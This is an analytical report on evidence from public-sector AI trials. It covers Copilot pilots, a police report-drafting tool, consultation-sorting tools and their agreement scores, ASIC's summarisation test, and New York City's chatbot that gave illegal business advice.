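In the document task, Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked people questions about an insurer's annual report. People with the AI tool finished in 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for people without it. Answers given with the tool scored 2.21 out of 4, 17% higher than the 1.89 for answers given without it. After the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and their scores on an earlier test without AI, the gain in quality was 0.23 points, or about 12%.

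Some of that gain may come from how the researchers worded the questions. Two questions invited a yes or no, such as whether the firm's organisational structure was clearly documented. Roughly a quarter to a third of the people without AI answered in about one word, which earned 0 or 1 out of 4. Hardly anyone with the tool did, because it tends to write a paragraph whatever the question. The researchers acknowledged this and said they would word the questions differently next time.

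The time saving is more convincing, even though participants recorded their own times. Seventeen minutes is a large gap, and people only had to note how long they took, not estimate how long the work would have taken otherwise. Many also said they had spent time experimenting with the tool and checking its answers, so practised users might be faster still.

The tool helped most when the answer was in one section of the report. When people had to gather information from throughout the report, those with the tool did worse than those without it. A busy official would probably most like to hand over the second kind of question.

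In the data task, people with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, 12% lower than the 36.5 scored by people without it. They took 33.5 minutes, compared with 32.5 for those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The people without AI had an Excel file with pivot tables, a standard way of summarising data, and many of them were data professionals who had chosen this task. Of the 67 people who did it, 49 had got full marks on the test beforehand. The trial mostly shows that a 2024 chatbot was much less effective than Excel for people who already knew Excel. It doesn't show how well the chatbot would have worked for people who can't build a pivot table, who may have more to gain.

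In the document task, where the earlier test did separate stronger from weaker participants, the weaker half gained most. With AI, their average score rose from 1.38 on the first test to 2.12 on the second. Part of that rise is probably regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next. The stronger half gives a cleaner comparison, as their scores fell on the harder second test, but less with AI (to 2.28) than without it (to 2.05).

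About a quarter of the people who started the trial dropped out, some because of holidays or other work. If people who found the tool frustrating were more likely to drop out, the results make the tool look better than it is, though there is no evidence from the trial that this happened on a large scale.

### Feeling faster

The other trial took place in a police department and is the only one of these studies that timed real work from computer records. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested Draft One, a product that transcribes body camera audio and uses a language model (GPT-4) to write a first draft of the incident report. The officer then edits the draft and confirms under oath that it is accurate. In Manchester, New Hampshire, the researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured the time between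 opening and submitting a report for 755 reports.

Researchers in Manchester found no significant difference in report-writing time between police officers who used Draft One, a product made by Axon, and those who did not. Reports in the department had previously taken 55 minutes on average, but the times varied so much that the researchers calculated they needed about 700 reports for a good chance of detecting a ten-minute saving. The trial could easily have missed a saving of five minutes. It would almost certainly have detected the 82% cut in writing time that an officer had claimed in Axon's publicity, which in Manchester would have been about 45 minutes a report. The researchers also compared how report times changed in the two groups over a full year, using 6,084 reports, and again found no effect.

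Officers' impressions were more favourable than the records. After a randomised trial in a single police department, apparently the same one, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed patrol officers and their supervisors. Of the officers who had used the tool, 48% said it saved them time. Supervisors also thought reports had become quicker to write.

Officers who had used the tool and those who had not used it gave similar answers about whether it made report writing faster. With so few officers, the survey could have missed a modest difference. But if weeks of use barely change people's opinion of a tool's speed, that opinion probably comes from their expectations or from what they heard from colleagues and the manufacturer. This is a serious problem for any trial that relies on users' estimates, including all the office assistant surveys.

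People may also be reporting reduced effort as saved time. Correcting a draft is less tiring than starting from a blank page, even if it takes just as long. Many of the Copilot users whom the Department for Work and Pensions interviewed said it reduced the mental effort of routine work, and one called the relief from "mundane stuff" a chance to do their actual job. An employer might reasonably pay for that benefit but shouldn't budget for it as hours saved.

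The police result doesn't carry over directly to a ministry. An officer has to check every line of a sworn report, and Axon says it plants errors in some drafts to make sure officers read them. This checking takes time that someone tidying up an internal email wouldn't spend. The officers' training was also brief, built around a 17-minute video. A civil servant who reads a summary instead of a hundred-page report skips most of the reading, and both the Irish trial and the observed sessions in London found the largest savings in this kind of work.

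## Have the savings become better services, lower costs or fewer staff?

Most of the trials didn't measure whether the savings led to better services, lower costs or fewer staff. None of the office assistant evaluations described so far reported shorter backlogs, quicker decisions for the public or smaller budgets. The UK government has nevertheless estimated that digital technology could be worth £45 billion a year, and one of the departments that tested Copilot plans to cut about a fifth of its posts.

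### From minutes to public benefit

The public benefits only if the saved time is real, staff spend it on other useful work, and that work changes something that citizens or the treasury can see.

Suppose an assistant saves each of the 20 officials in a licensing team 20 minutes a day. Together they gain 400 minutes a day, nearly one full-time post, but the time is spread across 20 people. A manager could use it by giving each official a few more applications to handle. Even then, applicants may wait as long as before. If a licence takes six weeks because another agency spends five of them writing a report, drafting the decision letter faster shortens the wait by almost nothing.

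Old computer systems cause similar delays. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, cites Anthony Finkelstein, a former government scientific adviser, on a pilot that couldn't go live without changes to several connected systems. Nobody could confidently predict what those changes would break.

The evidence on how staff used the time they saved is only anecdotal. Some of the people the Department for Business and Trade interviewed said they had moved on to more strategic work. Others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk, which may do some good but doesn't shorten waiting times.

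At the Australian Treasury, 61% of respondents said Copilot had reduced the time they spent on low-value tasks. One official used it to reformat a daily table of press coverage and spent the time saved on better commentary. The media summary took as long to produce as before, so this benefit would not show up in a measure of time saved. But 65% of managers saw no effect on the quality of their team's work. The evaluators suggested that improvements are hard to trace because colleagues revise most documents before they are final.

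Savings across the whole civil service also look smaller than in the trials. Bowie reports that only about 26% of UK civil servants said in the latest staff survey that AI saved them more than an hour a week, while the cross-government Copilot trial found savings of 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week. The two figures are compatible because the survey includes people who have no such tool or never open it, which also makes it the better guide to savings across government. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Bowie that departments with the most front-line work had the lowest savings. Front-line staff deal directly with the public, and some, such as jobcentre work coaches with back-to-back appointments, have little paperwork to speed up.

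### Did Copilot fail to raise productivity?

The Department for Business and Trade found no "robust evidence" that time savings were improving productivity. It said it had collected limited data on the question because "this was not a key aim of the evaluation". The report's summary omits both the word "robust" and this explanation, so anyone who reads only the summary could conclude that the department looked hard for a gain and found none.

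Productivity was one of the evaluation's three themes, but the questions on it were about time saved and extra tasks created. Productivity usually means how much people produce for a given amount of work, so to measure it the department would have had to count something like export enquiries answered per official, with and without Copilot.

The summary also says that colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it, but this evidence comes from a focus group of six people. The department's usage data supports a saving of 10 to 30 minutes a day for licence holders, or 2% to 7% of a working day, and few people could tell that a colleague had become 5% faster. The department didn't show a productivity gain, but its method would probably have missed a modest one, so "no productivity gain" is a poor summary of the pilot.

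### Closer to a measured result

Tools built for one job are easier to link to a measurable outcome. Probation officers in England and Wales, who supervise offenders in the community, use Justice Transcribe to take notes of their meetings. Bowie reports that between October 2025 and February 2026 it summarised more than 150,000 meetings and saved over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. These figures only measure time saved, but a probation service already records how many people each officer supervises and how many of them miss appointments or reoffend, so it has the data to measure results too.

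*Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) reports a more dramatic example, in which AI coding tools at the environment department did nine months of work in four weeks. This is a change in output, which the office assistant trials don't show. The nine months is presumably an estimate, since nobody would do the same work twice. Finishing software early also helps the public only once the software improves a service.

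### Thirteen minutes a week

An AI office assistant doesn't have to save much time to be worth its price. The Australian Treasury estimated that a mid-level official (grade APS6) would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to higher-value work to offset the cost of a Copilot licence.

The implied licence price can be worked out from the official's pay. iTnews puts the Treasury's APS6 salary at A$94,300 to A$114,243, or roughly A$48 to A$59 an hour over 52 paid weeks of 37.5 hours.

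yearly licence price = hourly pay × (13 ÷ 60) × 52

The result is about A$545 to A$660 a year, counting salary alone. If the Treasury also included pensions and office costs, it put a higher value on an hour of the official's time and assumed a higher price.

Thirteen minutes a week is less than three minutes a day, about a tenth of what UK users reported. The estimate does leave out several costs, but the ones that are easy to price don't change the answer much:

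- Half a day of training, spread over a year, adds about four minutes a week, which makes 17.
- If a fifth of licences sit unused, the remaining users have to save 22 minutes each to cover everyone's costs.
- If the supplier then doubles the price, they have to save 38 minutes, still under eight minutes a day.

The cost of checking is harder to estimate, because the time it takes depends on the task. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, people spent less time checking emails than they would have without Copilot in 51% of cases, but more time checking slides in 30% of cases. Users may have included some of this checking in their estimates and forgotten the rest. The calculation also omits security work, because that falls to IT staff, who have to decide what Copilot can access and correct file permissions that were already wrong.

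A bigger limitation is that the estimate puts a value on officials' time rather than measuring cash savings. The Treasury pays the official the same salary whether or not she uses the 13 minutes well, and pays for the licence on top. To recover the cost of the licences, a department with 1,000 of them would have to employ about six fewer officials at this grade. Otherwise it is spending more in the hope of better work. That may be sensible, but most of the Treasury's managers hadn't noticed any improvement. The Department for Business and Trade left value for money to a later evaluation.

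### Depending on one supplier

A senior official, speaking to Bowie under a pseudonym, said Microsoft had bundled Copilot into the UK government's existing Office subscriptions for a price rise of roughly 6%. A department that buys it this way can't easily weigh Copilot's cost against its benefits, because the alternative may be to replace the programs its staff use for nearly all their work.

MPs have begun to treat this kind of dependence as a risk in itself. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists heavy reliance on Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the data company Palantir among the main obstacles to digital government. The committee was most worried about Palantir, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in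 push to end US cloud grip* reports that the committee wants departments to reopen contracts to competition and use open standards.

Governments can also build their own tools, as the UK did with Redbox, but then they depend on the team that maintains them. The Incubator for AI, the central team behind Redbox, retired its code in December 2025. The Department for Business and Trade had set up its own copy in 2024 and changed it so much that users expecting the central product got something different. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department kept its version and renamed it DBT Assist. It offers tools for particular jobs instead of a blank chat window. One checks the papers that officials send to ministers, another finds information about companies in internal databases, and a planned third will help prepare trade negotiations.

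The same post advises other teams to measure carefully before claiming efficiency gains, but measurement has been slow. The Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025. Its *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) came out in September 2026, nine months after the central version of Redbox had closed.

### Where would £45 billion come from?

The £45 billion a year comes from a government plan, *A blueprint for modern digital government*. An MP asked why the figure didn't appear in the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. In a written reply, *Public Sector* (2025), Darren Jones, the minister in charge of public spending, called it "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits". The firm commitment was much smaller and required every department to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29.

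Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* points out that the £45 billion in savings has no deadline. A ministerial note on the estimate accepted that the savings depended on substantial investment and that the government had yet to work out the cost of the projects. The figure also covers digital technology in general, not just language models.

The trials can show how large that part might be. Public sector staff cost £260 billion a year, according to *Effective government workforce planning is key*, by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. If all 6.2 million employees saved 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the time would be worth about £15 billion, a third of the total savings. This estimate is very generous because it assumes that nurses, teachers and prison officers would save as much time as people who write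 briefings. It also counts all the time saved as money, though the government would have that money only if it employed fewer people.

Parliament's committees have been sceptical. The science committee treated the £45 billion figure as unsupported hype. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, wrote in early 2026 that the government's digital roadmap was "short on detail" about how and by when its projects would deliver the expected gains. The National Audit Office was milder and still expects substantial benefits, but *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the office called for better workforce planning to secure them.

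Departments may not be able to tell whether the savings have lowered their costs. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) found that departments track overall spending but lack a detailed understanding of what their services cost. If a department doesn't know what it costs to process one application, it can't show that a language model made processing cheaper.

Extra work could also use up the savings. The official who spoke to Bowie expects private companies to use AI to find people every benefit they are entitled to, for a small cut, and to make appeals and consultation responses much easier to write. People would get money they are owed, but the government would have more claims to pay and more letters to answer.

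### Fewer staff at the Department for Business and Trade

PCS, the largest civil service union, said the department plans to cut its staff from 8,000 to 6,500. It accused the department of "gambling on AI" to replace people who introduce British exporters to foreign buyers, and said the department hadn't shared a detailed rationale or business case. Prospect, another union, said the cuts were far deeper than those in other departments, with a 38% reduction planned in the group that works with business.

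In a written answer to parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, the minister Chris Bryant (2025) said the department was using AI to improve its services but was "not replacing staff with AI and digital technology". On the same day, he told parliament that the new export service would use technology to provide more cost-effective support. Both statements can be true if the department is cutting posts for other reasons and hopes technology will reduce the effect of the cuts, but staff might reasonably see little difference between that and being replaced by technology.

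The dispute was still going in July 2026. That month, Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026), an opinion piece from the FDA, a union for senior officials, criticised the "AI-enabled" restructure as change by stealth and argued that reform should involve staff rather than be imposed on them. An earlier FDA survey, cited by Bowie, found that only 29% of civil servants had been consulted about AI at work. Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI* (2026) reports that PCS has asked for national talks on the rules for using AI.

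The time savings in the Copilot pilot are too small to justify cuts on this scale. For 6,500 people to do the work of 8,000, each task would have to take about 19% less time, which is 84 minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The pilot's data suggests a saving of half an hour a day at most. The department will therefore have to drop some work, get much more from its other digital tools or ask people to work harder. Since it set its headcount target without showing any gain in productivity, a smaller workforce in 2027 won't be evidence that AI has taken over the lost staff's work.

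## How well do the models summarise and sort official documents?

Language models sort short consultation responses into themes about as consistently as many human coders do, although some of the published scores overstate how well they do. The best-known government test of summarising went badly, but it covered five documents and used a model that is now more than three years old. These single-task tools are easier to judge than a general office assistant because evaluators can check the output against the original text instead of asking users how much time they saved.

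### Five submissions to an inquiry

In 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, tested whether a language model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. It hired Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to run the test from 15 January to 16 February, according to ASIC's account on the finance site interest.co.nz. Meta's Llama 2 70B and ASIC staff summarised the same five submissions. Riotact (2024), a Canberra news site, reports that both were given the same instructions, to focus on references to ASIC and explain what they meant.

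Reviewers marked the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. The human summaries scored 81% overall and the model's 47%, according to the technology site Futurism. Reviewers said the model's summaries contained wrong information, missed nuance and emphasis, and misplaced context. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, called the model's summaries "bland" and said they hadn't really captured the points made in the submissions.

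The instructions probably suited people better than the model. A submission may mention the regulator a dozen times in passing and once in a serious accusation, and ASIC's own staff would know which mention mattered. Llama 2 also accepted only 4,096 tokens at once, about 3,000 words, so longer documents had to be split, and it is hard to judge a document's emphasis without seeing all of it.

Amazon sells AI services and had no obvious reason to make the model look bad, so the low score is believable for that model on that task, but it is weak evidence about other models. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports Amazon's warning that other promising models came out during the test. The team also had little time to improve the model's instructions. With only five documents, one or two very bad summaries could account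 for much of the gap.

Futurism suggested that AI might have no practical use in most workplaces, but five summaries are too few to support such a broad conclusion. In the Central Bank of Ireland's trial, the newer GPT-4o improved staff's answers about a long report, though that trial tested people working with the model rather than the model alone.

### How Consult sorts responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample, draw up a list of themes, and then go through the responses noting which themes each one mentions. The Incubator for AI, which built Redbox, also made a tool called Consult to do most of this work. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe how it handled a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures:

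1. Consult went through all the responses to each question, produced a long list of themes and condensed it into a shorter one.
2. Four officials edited the short list over several rounds. They could merge, split, reword or add themes, and they divided one theme about "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic.
3. A language model assigned each response to one or more of the agreed themes.
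4. Six officials split the responses between them. They saw each response beside the themes Consult had ticked, and changed any ticks they disagreed with.

Editing the themes was the hardest part for the officials. They said each round was as difficult as the last, and they worried about getting the list perfect because they couldn't change it later. After checking the responses, they thought they should have left more of Consult's original themes unchanged.

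### Scoring the sorting

The evaluations measure agreement with a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the themes Consult assigned that the reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult also assigned.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here is how it works for three invented responses about cosmetic injections.

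| Response | Consult's themes | Reviewer's themes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, training | Safety, training, cost | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Cost | Training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Age limits | Age limits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.6, although Consult got only one of the three responses exactly right. In the Scottish evaluation the average was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. An unchanged response scores 1, so the other 40% must have averaged only about 0.4. (This is approximate, because the analysts left out responses with no themes.)

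Consult has since sorted two much larger sets of responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry that drew more than 50,000 responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a similar tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

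| Evaluation | F1, tool against person | F1, person against person |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government (Consult) | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation |
| Water Commission (Consult) | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups of reviewers | 0.74 |
| Work and Pensions, main responses (Consult) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport, reviewers worked without seeing the tool's answers (CAT) | 0.75 | Measured on another scale |
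| Transport, reviewers corrected the tool's answers (CAT) | 0.93 | Measured on another scale |

### Why two people disagree

Suppose someone writes that only doctors and nurses should be allowed to give cosmetic injections. One reviewer might label this "training", another "safety" and a third both. All three choices are reasonable, so no tool could get a perfect score of 1 against every reviewer. In an earlier evaluation of Consult, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses.

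This makes agreement between people the natural benchmark, and on the later consultations Consult agreed with reviewers more often than they agreed with each other. A tool can do this by being more consistent than people. Suppose each reviewer departs from the most natural reading of a response one time in five, at random, and the tool never does. The tool will match each reviewer 80% of the time, but two reviewers will both give the natural reading only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

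However, reviewers in the Scottish and the Work and Pensions evaluations saw Consult's answers before giving their own, and this alone could produce the same figures. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. If two reviewers start from the themes Consult ticked and each independently changes a fifth of the responses, each will agree with Consult 80% of the time, and both will leave its answer unchanged 64% of the time. This would be true even if a reviewer starting from scratch would have chosen quite different themes.

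The Department for Transport's evaluation included some blind coding, which can distinguish between these explanations. Its tool scored 0.75 against people who hadn't seen the tool's answers and 0.93 against people who were correcting them. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the consultations, but anchoring to the tool's answers probably explains a good part of it.

The Department for Transport also compared people with each other, using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On eight questions coded by paid online workers, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another, which supports the idea that it is more consistent than they are. On another question, two of the department's own researchers independently coded the same 50 responses, and agreed with each other at 0.77 but with the tool at only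 0.60. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, the researchers were correcting the tool's answers, which may explain why they agreed with it more (0.92) than with each other (0.75). The tool therefore seems to be about as good as paid online workers and perhaps worse than trained researchers, though one question and 50 responses are too little evidence to be sure.

Another problem with the Work and Pensions comparison is that its two scores come from different rounds of checking. The score of 0.71 for agreement between people comes from the first round, and Consult's 0.82 comes from the second. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the rounds, and clearer themes would probably have helped people agree with each other too.

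Consult's scores on responses sent through a campaign website changed a lot between rounds. The responses answered questions such as how losing PIP, a disability benefit, would affect the respondent's life. In the first round, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second round it scored 0.86. The themes probably improved, or the reviewers became readier to accept Consult's answers, since Consult itself is unlikely to have improved that much. The Incubator for AI concluded from the two rounds that Consult matches and may surpass human agreement, but the second round had no score between human reviewers for comparison.

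The government's announcement about the Water Commission makes a more basic mistake. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups in almost 83% of cases, and the announcement compares this with the 55% of cases in which the groups agreed with each other. But Consult had two chances to match someone and each group had only one. A tool that matched each group 55% of the time, and both at once 30% of the time, would score 80% on this measure, even though it agreed with each group no more often than the groups agreed with each other. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison.

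### Where the errors fall

Policy officials mostly want to know which concerns came up most often, so scattered mistakes in individual responses may not matter. Makinson and colleagues report that Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes almost identically, with a theme's rank differing by less than one place on average for most questions.

Small changes in the counts can change which theme ranks first. In Makinson and colleagues' example question, Consult found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277. After the reviewers' corrections, A had 250 and B had 329. The evaluation describes the top three themes as unchanged. They were the same three themes, but in a different order, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer.

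Most of that change came from a few themes. Reviewers removed theme A 84 times, more than half of all the removals on that question. When several people code the responses, their random slips partly cancel out in the totals, but a tool that applies one theme too broadly will tend to repeat the mistake throughout the consultation. A repeated mistake is also easier to fix, because an official who spots it early can reword the theme and run the sorting again.

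Themes missing from the list are a more serious problem, since the tool can't count them properly however accurately it labels responses. Scottish reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, compared with 47 for Consult. Some of the reviewers' uses were slips or just a way of marking negative responses, but others marked points that the list had missed. The reviewers later found that Consult's original long list had covered most of these points, so condensing and editing it had removed useful themes.

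In blind tests, the Department for Transport's tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, or 75%. On live consultations, where officials started from the tool's own list, the figure was 90%. To find themes the tool missed, officials read a random sample of responses, which in one of the department's examples was 120 out of 5,000. A sample of that size has about a 0.2% chance of missing a theme that appears in 5% of responses, and a 30% chance of missing one that appears in 1%.

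A point that few people raise in a consultation can still be important. People choose whether to respond, so the number who raise a point doesn't show how many of the public agree with it, and one engineer's warning may deserve more attention than many general complaints. The Department for Transport's tool therefore lists rare but potentially useful points separately. The Water Commission's team used Consult and also read stakeholders' responses in detail.

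Neither tool has shown a clear bias against particular groups. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. The Department for Transport found no consistent differences by age, education, language or ethnicity, but it recruited the respondents for that test through Prolific, so they were probably comfortable writing online.

### How much checking is left?

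The Scottish reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check a response. They wanted to stop checking every response, but only once they had more confidence in the sorting. When it announced the Scottish results, the UK government said Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing each response.

Consult took about two hours and cost £240 to process the Water Commission's responses, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the pace of the Scottish trial, experts could check about 3,400 responses in that time, or 7% of 50,000. That may well be enough if the sample is random, because officials can estimate the error rate and look for themes with repeated errors.

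Checking only the doubtful cases would be more efficient, but the models haven't been very useful for finding them. The Department for Transport looked at the probability its model gave to each answer, hoping that low probabilities would mark the likely errors. The model gave a probability close to 100% to every answer the team tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong.

Even with checking, the savings look large. The government estimates that sorting responses takes 75,000 days of staff time a year and costs £20 million, or about £267 a day. At that rate, the 22 hours of checking cost roughly £780, which is three times the computing bill but far less than having people sort 50,000 responses. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official page on Consult, reports that early testing suggested the tool was 400 times cheaper than existing methods. With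 about 500 consultations a year, existing methods cost an average of £40,000 per consultation, so the tool would cost £100. That £100 can't cover much human work, because it wouldn't pay for half a day of an official's time.

The Department for Transport estimates a more modest saving of 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, because people still have to design the questions, review the themes and write the report. It says its tool has saved about £0.5 million so far, compared with having people rigorously analyse every response. Departments don't always do that for large consultations, so some of the £0.5 million is money they would never have spent. In those cases, the benefit is that every response gets at least some attention.

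### Redbox at the Department for Business and Trade

Redbox, which answers whatever staff ask about their documents, is much harder to evaluate than Consult, whose evaluators could compare one set of ticks with another. The Department for Business and Trade tested its own version of Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025. A month before the trial began, *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024) described early results from a first group of users as promising.

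The Department for Business and Trade trialled Redbox, a tool that used the model Claude 3 Sonnet to summarise documents or answer questions about them, with citations for users to check. About 200 people were in the trial in February 2025 and around 50 used Redbox each day, according to *DBT*, the department's public record of the tool. They uploaded trade negotiation papers, product safety standards, briefings and information about companies considering investing in the UK. The department told staff not to rely on Redbox where a mistake could have severe consequences.

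To find relevant text, Redbox cut each document into passages and turned each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers representing their meaning. It kept only passages whose similarity to the question was at least 0.65, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The team set this threshold high to keep out irrelevant text, but it can also exclude relevant passages with unusual wording.

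The evaluators planned surveys before and after the trial, a week-long diary, interviews and a cost-benefit analysis. Users could also flag poor answers in Redbox. None of these methods measures accuracy well, because nobody marks the answers against the documents.

The department's record cites general test scores for the model, such as 79% on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Those scores don't show how often Redbox would misstate a clause in a trade agreement. The team could have tested this on a small scale by asking specialists to write correct answers to 50 real questions and scoring Redbox against them.

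The government stopped developing the central version of Redbox, which had 5,330 users at its peak, because suppliers had begun to include similar assistants, such as Copilot, in software that departments already bought, not because of poor accuracy. Dennen and Chernbumroong describe the Department for Business and Trade's later move to tools for particular jobs, and argue that the most valuable government tools are tailored to a particular professional context. Narrow tools are also much easier to test, since the team can define a correct answer in advance.

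### Which tasks went well?

The models did best when the text was short and the range of possible answers was limited. In the consultations that the Department for Transport's tool analysed, responses to most questions averaged fewer than 100 words, and the model only had to check whether each theme on a list was present. ASIC's model, by contrast, had to identify the important points in a long submission. The Central Bank of Ireland's trial similarly found that performance was better on questions about one section of a report than on questions about the whole report.

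The age of the model also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the task because the consultation tools ran on newer models than Llama 2, which ASIC used. In the Department for Business and Trade's observed sessions, Copilot users summarised two reports fairly accurately, so long documents may no longer be as difficult for models as they were for Llama 2.

Newer models still make mistakes of interpretation. Amazon had concluded from the ASIC test that summarising needs a person who can "read between the lines". The Department for Transport's reviewers had nearly the opposite complaint, that the tool had assigned themes to some responses without enough direct evidence in the text. A few such errors may not affect the ranking in a consultation with thousands of responses, but they matter more in a summary of one person's asylum interview or social care assessment, where there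 are no other responses to offset them.

Some tasks are also much easier to check than others. An official can take seconds to compare a short response with the themes assigned to it, but can find an omission in a summary only by reading the whole document.

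## Why did New York City's chatbot give illegal advice?

New York City's chatbot gave illegal advice because its language model drew false conclusions from official text, and because the city released it without catching mistakes that simple tests would have exposed. A restaurant owner who asks a chatbot about tips doesn't know the rule and has only the answer to go on, whereas an official who checks a model's work on a consultation response can compare it with the original.

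The city launched the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, a website where it hoped New Yorkers would eventually find and apply for all city services. In its launch announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), the City of New York promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on avoiding fines. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI services, and the city called it a pilot.

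### What reporters asked

Five months later, reporters at The Markup, a non-profit news site, tested the chatbot for *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2024). They asked whether landlords had to accept tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and the chatbot wrongly answered no. One reporter once got the correct answer, but when ten of the site's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one.

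If the chatbot had been wrong only half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in 1,000. So unless it had got worse since its launch, anyone who had asked it about vouchers once or twice before launch would probably have seen the mistake.

The table lists this and other wrong answers from the spring of 2024. Rosalind Black, a housing lawyer at the charity Legal Services NYC, found the answer about lockouts. The one about the minimum wage comes from Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (2024).

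| Subject | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords can refuse them | Illegal, except in some small buildings where the landlord's family lives |
| Tips | Employers can take a cut | Section 196-d of the state's Labor Law forbids it |
| Cash | Businesses can refuse it | Stores have had to accept it since November 2020 |
| Locking out a tenant | Legal | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
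| Funeral prices | Businesses can conceal them | The Federal Trade Commission forbids it |
| Minimum wage | $15 an hour | $16 an hour |

Some answers were absurd. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the chatbot said restaurants could serve cheese a rat had bitten, as long as they told their customers.

These tests don't give an error rate, because reporters picked questions where a wrong answer would matter. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, which could also be true. It is hard to know whether anyone acted on the wrong answers.

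### From a correct rule to a false conclusion

Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the chatbot's full answer about tips. The answer began with "Yes", then correctly stated that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, who must report them in turn. The next sentence concluded, "Therefore", that the employer could take a portion of the tips.

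That doesn't follow, because a duty to report money gives nobody a right to keep it. Employers also report their workers' wages.

In an interview republished by Nieman Lab, Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, was confident that the chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, as GOV.UK Chat does. For the tips question, the chatbot linked to the city's page on payroll and tip reporting, but the page didn't cover whether employers may keep tips.

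A careful clerk would have noticed the gap and looked elsewhere, but a language model only continues text with what is likely to come next, and a confident answer is likely to follow a question and a passage about tips. Opening with "Yes" probably made things worse, because the model was then more likely to justify that answer than to withdraw it.

Finding a page that contains the answer wouldn't guarantee a correct reply either. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting such errors, gives the example of a small model asked to describe a restaurant from its record. The record listed outdoor seating as "False", but the model wrote that the restaurant had it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), researchers asked the chatbot LeChat about bus refunds and got an answer based on airline rules. They concluded that the chatbots they tested combined keywords into plausible answers that weren't necessarily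 correct.

Retrieval is especially weak support for a claim that no rule exists. The chatbot answered that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash. A search returns only a few passages, and if none of them contains a cash rule, there could still be one in the other 2,000 pages or in a law those pages don't mention. Some of the rules may not have been on the pages at all, since the pages described city services for businesses and the ban on employers taking workers' tips is state law.

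Soma suspected a simpler fault, that the city hadn't loaded its documents properly, because he had quickly built a similar chatbot that answered some of the same questions correctly. The city chatbot's answer about tips is evidence against this, since it cited a real city page on the subject. But his demonstration suggests that the city could have done much better with the same kind of technology. He thought it was almost impossible to make such a chatbot right every time, though getting it right most of the time was easy.

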